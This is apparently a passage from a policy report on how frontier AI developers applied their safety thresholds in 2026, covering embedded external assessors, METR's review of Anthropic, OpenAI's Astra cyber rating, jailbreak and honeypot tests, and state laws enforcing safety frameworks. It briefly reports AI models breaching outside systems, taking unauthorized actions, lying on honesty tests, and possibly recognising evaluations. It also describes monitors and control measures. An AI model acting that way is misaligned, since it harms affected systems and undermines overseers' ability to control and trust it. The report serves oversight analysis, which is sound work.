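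Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, discussed the February rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

### Anthropic's annual check on procedure

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer might check whether Risk Reports came out on time and whether the right people approved them. The review is not meant to judge whether those people were right about the risk, so Anthropic would pass if it followed every step but badly underestimated a danger.

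The review happens regardless of how capable the models are or how much the company has redacted. However, the policy doesn't require the Trust to approve this reviewer, its conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to the reviewer, and Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the findings.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Testing a model just before release can miss earlier problems. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks depend on both the model and how the company monitors and controls it. Apollo concluded that evaluators needed the same access as employees.

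On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had announced a similar plan. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

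| Assessor | What it examines | Initial scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
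| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |

The assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on what each project needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit's staff will have access to at least one internal-only model and to documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce can publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

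If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at the company, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take its concerns directly to the committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee can delay a release. Assessors can give it a reason to do so but can't force it to, which is about as close as any outsider comes to stopping a release.

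Publication rules vary by assessor and by how the assessor obtained the information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the importance of "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

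A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours or misunderstandings as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep some true and embarrassing statements out of the report.

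Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found serious deception in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public. This gap is odd because OpenAI says the programme focuses on training and internal use, although the company probably also has more legitimate secrets there than elsewhere.

OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally restricts people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses, so that assessors don't soften a report in the hope of a job. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff who work on site, and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality.

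*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) reports that critics quickly compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee with damaging information might well keep quiet.

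OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

METR will be able to set its own priorities within the training run it examines, which is far more than most outside testers get. But Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

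GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended more two months earlier: continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. OpenAI's programme has a route for escalation, but Transluce's first visit lasts only six weeks. A fuller assessment is due to follow in early 2027, on terms the two organisations haven't yet settled.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

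The most complete test of outside scrutiny so far took place at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast the company's research was accelerating and a separate review of what the company had written on the subject in its August Risk Report.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed roughly 15 employees and studied staff surveys, results from unreleased models, and internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. But Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

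METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true factor near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was an index that combines benchmark scores, on which progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

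When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', which would make the lower figure misleading. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but was substantially uncertain about this. It was more confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change.

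These numbers matter because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress. The August Risk Report covered February to July and ran to 186 pages, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in the report, but was less confident than before because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

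METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could also compare the public report with the private one. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought the true figure was probably below that, but also found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

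Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but readers of the public report could not have known how close that estimate was to the threshold, or how unsure the company was about which side it was on. They could learn this only from someone who had read both versions and had the right to publish what they found.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and say whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

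The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. The public has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's alone because METR doesn't sell the models.

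The review also came late, 83 days after Anthropic published the Risk Report and almost four months after the date of the models it discussed. Anthropic's policy sets a 30-day timetable for formal reviews, which might have been too short for the work METR did. Requiring an investigation this deep before release would delay some models by months, unless the evaluators were already in place and up to date when the company proposed the release.

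The findings reached general readers the same day through an Associated Press report published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). MPR News reported that they also raised concern in the field about how close companies were to having AI build its own successors, and some people called for new regulation. METR had no power to slow Anthropic's research, but it gave people who might want to slow it a much better estimate of its pace.

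### Payment, selection and secrecy

An evaluator that earns fees from a developer has a reason not to offend it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although the company gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for analysing data. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce either, but it covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Working without fees removes the most direct financial pressure, but evaluators must then find other funding, which limits how many people they can send.

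Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an assessor to evaluate a company that might buy it.

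Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to invite it back. METR and Apollo have built much of their reputations on seeing things that other researchers can't, and a company could respond to a harsh report by choosing a gentler evaluator next time. Anthropic's rule against reviewers who depend "entirely" on AI companies would exclude only extreme cases. The fear of losing access can be exaggerated, since Anthropic gave METR far more access in August despite METR's criticism in May, but this is one company's behaviour over a few months. A legally required audit would at least not depend on the developer's invitation.

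Developers have reasonable grounds for choosing which outsiders get access. An outsider with access to source code and unreleased models could steal them or accidentally pass secrets to a rival. Few people can do outside reviews, so METR and Apollo work with one company after another. This lets them compare developers better than a newcomer could, but if they share a blind spot, it will affect the whole industry.

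Anthropic gives four main reasons for redacting its Risk Reports: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Some secrets fall under more than one of these. For example, a method that makes training much faster is commercially valuable, and publishing it could also speed up less careful developers. The safety argument is therefore sound in many cases, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument. Anthropic's formal review process addresses this by having a reviewer who has read the redacted passages say publicly whether the stated reasons justify the redactions.

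Delays in publication raise a similar difficulty. Publishing a working jailbreak for Heron before the developer had fixed it would help attackers, so it makes sense to give the company some time. But if testers also had to keep quiet about the existence of a serious flaw, the developer could launch Heron and sign up customers before the public knew about the flaw. If their agreement with the developer allows it, testers can often avoid this by announcing early that they have found a serious problem and withholding the details until the company has fixed it.

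## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI decided it could release Astra even though the model had reached the company's highest level for cyberattack. Two months later, Anthropic declared it had met its threshold for automated research, but didn't say that any existing model had crossed it. Each time, the company judged its own evidence, but the cases differ in what the company held back while it decided and in how much anyone else could check.

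### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Under the policy then in force, Anthropic could release a model that was far enough below every threshold for ordinary safeguards to be enough. It could also release a model above a threshold, provided the company had put its stronger ASL-3 protections in place and confirmed that the model needed nothing further.

According to Claude Opus 4's system card, people who used the model in a trial to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic didn't conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer show that it was safely below. As a precaution, Anthropic released it with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary safeguards.

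Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of those protections so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. That argument is reasonable for this particular danger, but Opus 4 met a lower standard than the one in force at the start of the month.

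Anthropic announced its finding, the new protections, and the model at the same time, so the public could not object before the release. It announced no delay, and the precaution mostly affected how customers could use the model.

### Astra: three announcements in 25 days

OpenAI gave much more notice. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

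| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded about Astra | What it held back or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical | Paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding announced | Restarted the large run |
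| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release; still held back some small experimental runs |

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders couldn't tell how long the delay would be.

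The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. In its August account, OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, and had focused on the runs it thought most dangerous. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring for every use with tools. Much of the work with Astra remained paused while engineers moved that work to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

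News reports overstated the finding. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI had written only that it might. The difference matters because OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at Critical until the company has specified what the safeguards must achieve. OpenAI took many precautions before it was sure of the Critical rating, but the company itself judged when it was sure. It announced the rating four days after restarting the large run.

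OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements for that run were in place by then. The August account had described security controls for Astra without presenting them as the standard for Critical models. On 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from carrying out the most serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. In the same announcement, it judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, so critics could not dispute the requirements before OpenAI applied them. OpenAI didn't name in the announcement who made the judgement, though under the framework it belongs to the chief executive or a designee.

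### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol on this test while producing far less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

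Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and an operating system. It discovered unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, but the published examples cover only a few. Readers have to trust that the rest of the investigation justified "many". This gap matters less than it would if OpenAI had used the same evidence to clear a model, because a mistaken Critical rating mainly leads to unnecessary safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute later provided independent support, reporting in December 2026 that Astra models with their safeguards off could take over its hardest simulated company network unaided.

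### How well the safeguards worked

OpenAI published two direct comparisons with the previous model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden cyber requests refused when testers used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model went after off-limits bait | 56% | None |

On the first test, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, a large improvement on Sol's 41%. But if attempts were independent, someone making eight would still have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. Astra's refusals alone would not meet xAI's limit of 5%, although the comparison is rough because the companies use different questions.

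But refusals are only the first layer. OpenAI also uses classifiers and later checks for misuse, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no combined figure for these layers and left further details of its safeguard testing to the system card, which it would publish at launch.

The second test used "honeypots", which are tempting targets placed where a misbehaving model might attack them. OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. It ran them without their cyber safeguards, so the results reflect the models' own behaviour. Astra never attacked the surrounding systems. In a separate test, it never tried to get round an automatic reviewer's decision to deny it permission for an action.

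A result of zero is hard to interpret without the number of tests, which OpenAI's announcement didn't give. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent tests, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. With 1,000 tests, the limit falls to about 0.3%. The usual rule of thumb for 95% confidence is three divided by the number of tests. Astra may also have recognised some of the honeypots as tests, the same doubt Apollo Research had about Gemini 4 Argon.

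OpenAI added that, according to its own later testing, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging for customer products, but the models involved in the breach were running inside the company with reduced safeguards, so the result is little evidence of how safe the next internal test will be.

### Who could use Astra first

OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available but restrict its most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, and access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work. This would let OpenAI learn from a few users before many more had access.

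Everyone else would get the model with an additional monitor that checks its reasoning and actions and can stop anything that looks unauthorised. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be asked to review the action before it continues. For developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops. Asking the user is a sensible check on a model that has misunderstood its instructions, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants the harmful result, so the refusals and misuse classifiers have to cover that case.

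OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including long tasks unrelated to security. It chose to start with more interruptions than it wanted in the long run and reduce them later.

Before the launch, outsiders knew Astra's rating, a few test results and the plan for access. OpenAI had promised in August to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. In its September announcement, it mentioned external red-teaming but did not report any outside tester's conclusions.

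### How Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research

Anthropic's most important decision of 2026 involved its threshold for automated research, which it had rewritten several times. At the start of the year, its policy still had two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

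On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It conceded that ruling this level out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain the main risks from a misaligned model and how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for new models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

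Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the two levels with a single, more demanding threshold. AI could cross it by, for example, compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic now says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards, which would restore something like the lower level it removed.

The wording of version 3.0 could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. These can be very different. If AI tools let every researcher write twice as many experiments, but the company has no more computing power to run them, capabilities may improve only slightly faster. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of improvement in capabilities.

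Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, excluded the case in which AI only makes up for a slowdown in progress from other sources. The company thought the trend might then continue without accelerating.

Both changes excluded situations that a reader could previously have counted as meeting the threshold. Anthropic called the April revision mostly a clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes to the threshold. Both changes had good reasons, since a tool that saves researchers time is much less alarming than AI progress that accelerates itself. But the July wording took effect only a week before the date of the models that Anthropic assessed in its August *Risk Report* (2026). A company that can redefine a threshold this close to an assessment needs to explain the change well, and the report does include a section on it.

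The words "or expect", however, let Anthropic declare the threshold met before the faster progress appears in its results.

### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic made that declaration in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to disclose the risks to its business. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph.

In the original filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after the fact. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding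 the threshold.

The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also didn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, which is the other way to cross the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because a company can expect its next models to speed up research even if the current one doesn't speed it up enough to meet the threshold.

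METR had given outsiders some warning five days earlier, when it suggested that the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. That disagreement was about past data, which METR could examine. The November declaration, however, depends on forecasts, and METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing forecasts for future models.

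In its filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. People who followed Anthropic's safety policy but not its share sale could easily have missed the news.

### What Anthropic must do now

Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Its policy attaches several duties to the threshold, each with its own conditions.

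| Duty in version 3.4 | When it applies | Position after the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the company's plans for security, logging, alignment testing and red-teaming | When the threshold is met | Applies, but the policy sets no deadline |
| Complete an external review | When a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted | Does not apply to Mythos 5.2; could apply to a later report |
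| Publish an analysis within 30 days | When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly | Applies only if it has such a model in use |
| Delay development until there is a strong safety argument | When Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Probably does not apply |
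| Match competitors' safeguards, delaying if necessary | When there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | No public evidence that it applies |

The plans in the first row are the clearest consequence, because they depend on the threshold and not on a particular model. They include ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system, in which Anthropic records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Anthropic had begun some of this work long before the declaration, announcing in April that it had launched its security projects.

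Anthropic had also finished one of its plans, reaching its red-teaming goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself. The goal covered only classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it doesn't show that the company is equally good at finding ways to misuse a model for hacking.

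The rule on external review is harder to apply. In the list of company plans, Anthropic says that its Risk Reports on this work will be subject to review by at least one disinterested outsider, and it doesn't mention redactions. According to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule in the body of the policy presumably governs. That rule applies only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

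But one of the threshold's two tests measures the pace of progress across several generations of models, so it doesn't directly apply to a single model. On a strict reading, a model can be highly capable only if it could replace the company's researchers, but on a looser one, it also qualifies if its use is driving the acceleration. Anthropic seems to accept something like the looser reading, since it considered whether Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold. It concluded that the model had not, so the declaration doesn't by itself make any released model highly capable.

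Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. If it covers no model that Anthropic has found to be highly capable, it won't require an external review, even though the company has declared the threshold met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still request a review.

The duty to delay, the strongest in the policy, comes closer to applying because it covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The filing could support this part, depending on how soon the expected models arrive. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, so the duty applies least when the race is close. Such evidence seems unlikely, since Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's chief executive says American frontier companies are rarely more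 than a few months apart.

### Pauses that no threshold required

Anthropic did delay its next model, but it presented the delay as a choice. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work.

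Some news reports described a pause in releases rather than a delay in pretraining. Eadicicco (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. A release pause would keep finished models from the public, whereas a pretraining delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

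Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay, and he didn't attribute it to the threshold declaration either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company will decide in January whether its progress is satisfactory. Outsiders will find that decision hard to assess unless Anthropic publishes what it was trying to achieve. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

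Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. This may be more useful than a single delay, because it gives safety staff time to find problems in each such model before it is used to develop the next.

Earlier in the year, incidents had changed the companies' practices faster than capability thresholds had. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had entered outside systems. The disclosures prompted a wave of concern while lawmakers worked on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. The breach at Hugging Face, over which California later sued OpenAI, led to much of the new isolation and monitoring described above, but OpenAI told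 reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone.

Anthropic paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and stopped developing some new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) added that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. The public learned of both companies' pauses only afterwards, OpenAI's two-week pause on 18 August and Anthropic's in September.

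An incident is in some ways a better trigger than a test score, because nobody has to argue about whether a model can break into a real system once it has done so. But a developer that waits for an incident acts only after someone else has suffered some of the harm.

### Google's alert and xAI's narrow pass

Google's alert thresholds are meant to give an earlier warning. In its technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google (2025) said Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the Critical level. Google thought revisions of the model might reach that level within a few months. It sped up its work on safeguards and began its response plan, but announced no delay to the model.

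The public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro by then. Google had released an experimental version on 25 March 2025 and didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later. A hacker can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, even if the label is a fair warning about the model's quality.

xAI was slower to publish its results. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published the model card on 20 August. According to the card, the model lied in 43% of cases on MASK, the honesty test for which xAI's framework sets a limit of one-half. When xAI released Grok 4.1 that November, the rate was 49% if the model reasoned before answering and 46% if it didn't.

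Grok 4.1 therefore passed, although it was less honest on this test than the model it replaced. The margin was so small that the model's true rate might well have been above the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a result near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction, so a company would need a result of about 47% or less to be confident that the true rate was below 50%.

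## What can be done if a developer breaks or rewrites its own rules?

If Grok 4.1 had given dishonest answers in 51% of cases on the honesty test and xAI had released it anyway, the company would have broken its own rule. Any consequences would have depended on whether anyone could demand an explanation and act if it was inadequate.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or an institution. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a damaged public image, or formal, such as fines and dismissals.

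By this definition, a developer doesn't become accountable just by publishing a safety framework or a Risk Report. People can judge these documents, but they also need a way to get answers from the company and impose consequences for bad decisions.

### What the companies' own rules provide

The table applies this test to the seven frameworks. The rows for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 texts.

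| Developer | Who receives the explanation | Who can question and judge it | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust; the public, with redactions | Board and Trust; external reviewers in some circumstances | Board or Trust can reject a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Board's Safety and Security Committee | The committee and the full board | Board can reverse a release decision |
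| Google DeepMind | An unnamed governance function | The same function | Withhold approval |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance | The same executives, with oversight by the board and internal auditors | Withhold approval |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Senior leadership | Withhold approval |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | The same leaders | Keep the model inside the company |
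| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Most of the powers in the last column apply before a release, so they can prevent a mistake but can't be used to penalise anyone for it. A board can dismiss an executive who broke the rules, but it would have that power even without a safety framework.

Outside reviewers can question a developer and publish their judgement, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report, but any consequences are up to others.

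A company can also change a rule before it would have to break it. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it from doing so.

### State laws that enforce a company's promises

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state penalise them for not following it. The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), also covers missing documents, unreported incidents and certain false statements. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

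California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach, and each developer decides how to measure catastrophic risk and how much of it to accept.

The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vague. Suppose two companies have models identical to the invented Heron. One promises two weeks of attacks by outside experts before any release, and the other promises "appropriate testing". Both release their models after two days of testing. The first company has broken its framework and may owe a penalty. The second probably hasn't broken its own, although its model is just as dangerous.

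Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. In an early dispute in February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber capability but released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act alone for long periods. A company that drafted an ambiguous rule can usually offer a reading under which it complied, and nobody will know how much weight such a reading deserves until a court rules on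 one of these texts.

SB 53 treats a rewrite differently from a breach. A large developer can materially change its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Heron's developer dropped its promise of two weeks' testing and explained why, it could release the model after two days of testing without breaching the new framework. The justification at least makes the change visible, which helps because Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

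The bill was stricter in several ways before it passed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The amendments also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An earlier draft, which the committee also analysed, would have required audits, but the final law does not. That requirement would have started in 2030, to give the new profession of AI auditing time to grow.

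The public sees only part of what developers tell the state. *Cal. SB 53* requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but exempts these documents from public records requests. Secrecy may encourage companies to report candidly, and some reports could help attackers if published. But secrecy also means that outsiders can't easily tell whether the attorney general has overlooked a breach.

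Employees have the clearest right to bring their own case. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that whistleblowers can sue over violations of their rights and recover their legal fees. Such a suit protects the employee who reported a concern about a release, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the release.

### New York, and audits in Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents instead of California's 15 days. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million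 for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the act with California's law because both mainly require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this requirement, part of the state's SB 315, as having no counterpart in California or New York. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law's first duties, on disclosure and whistleblowers, start in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that those on frameworks and audits don't start until January 2028.

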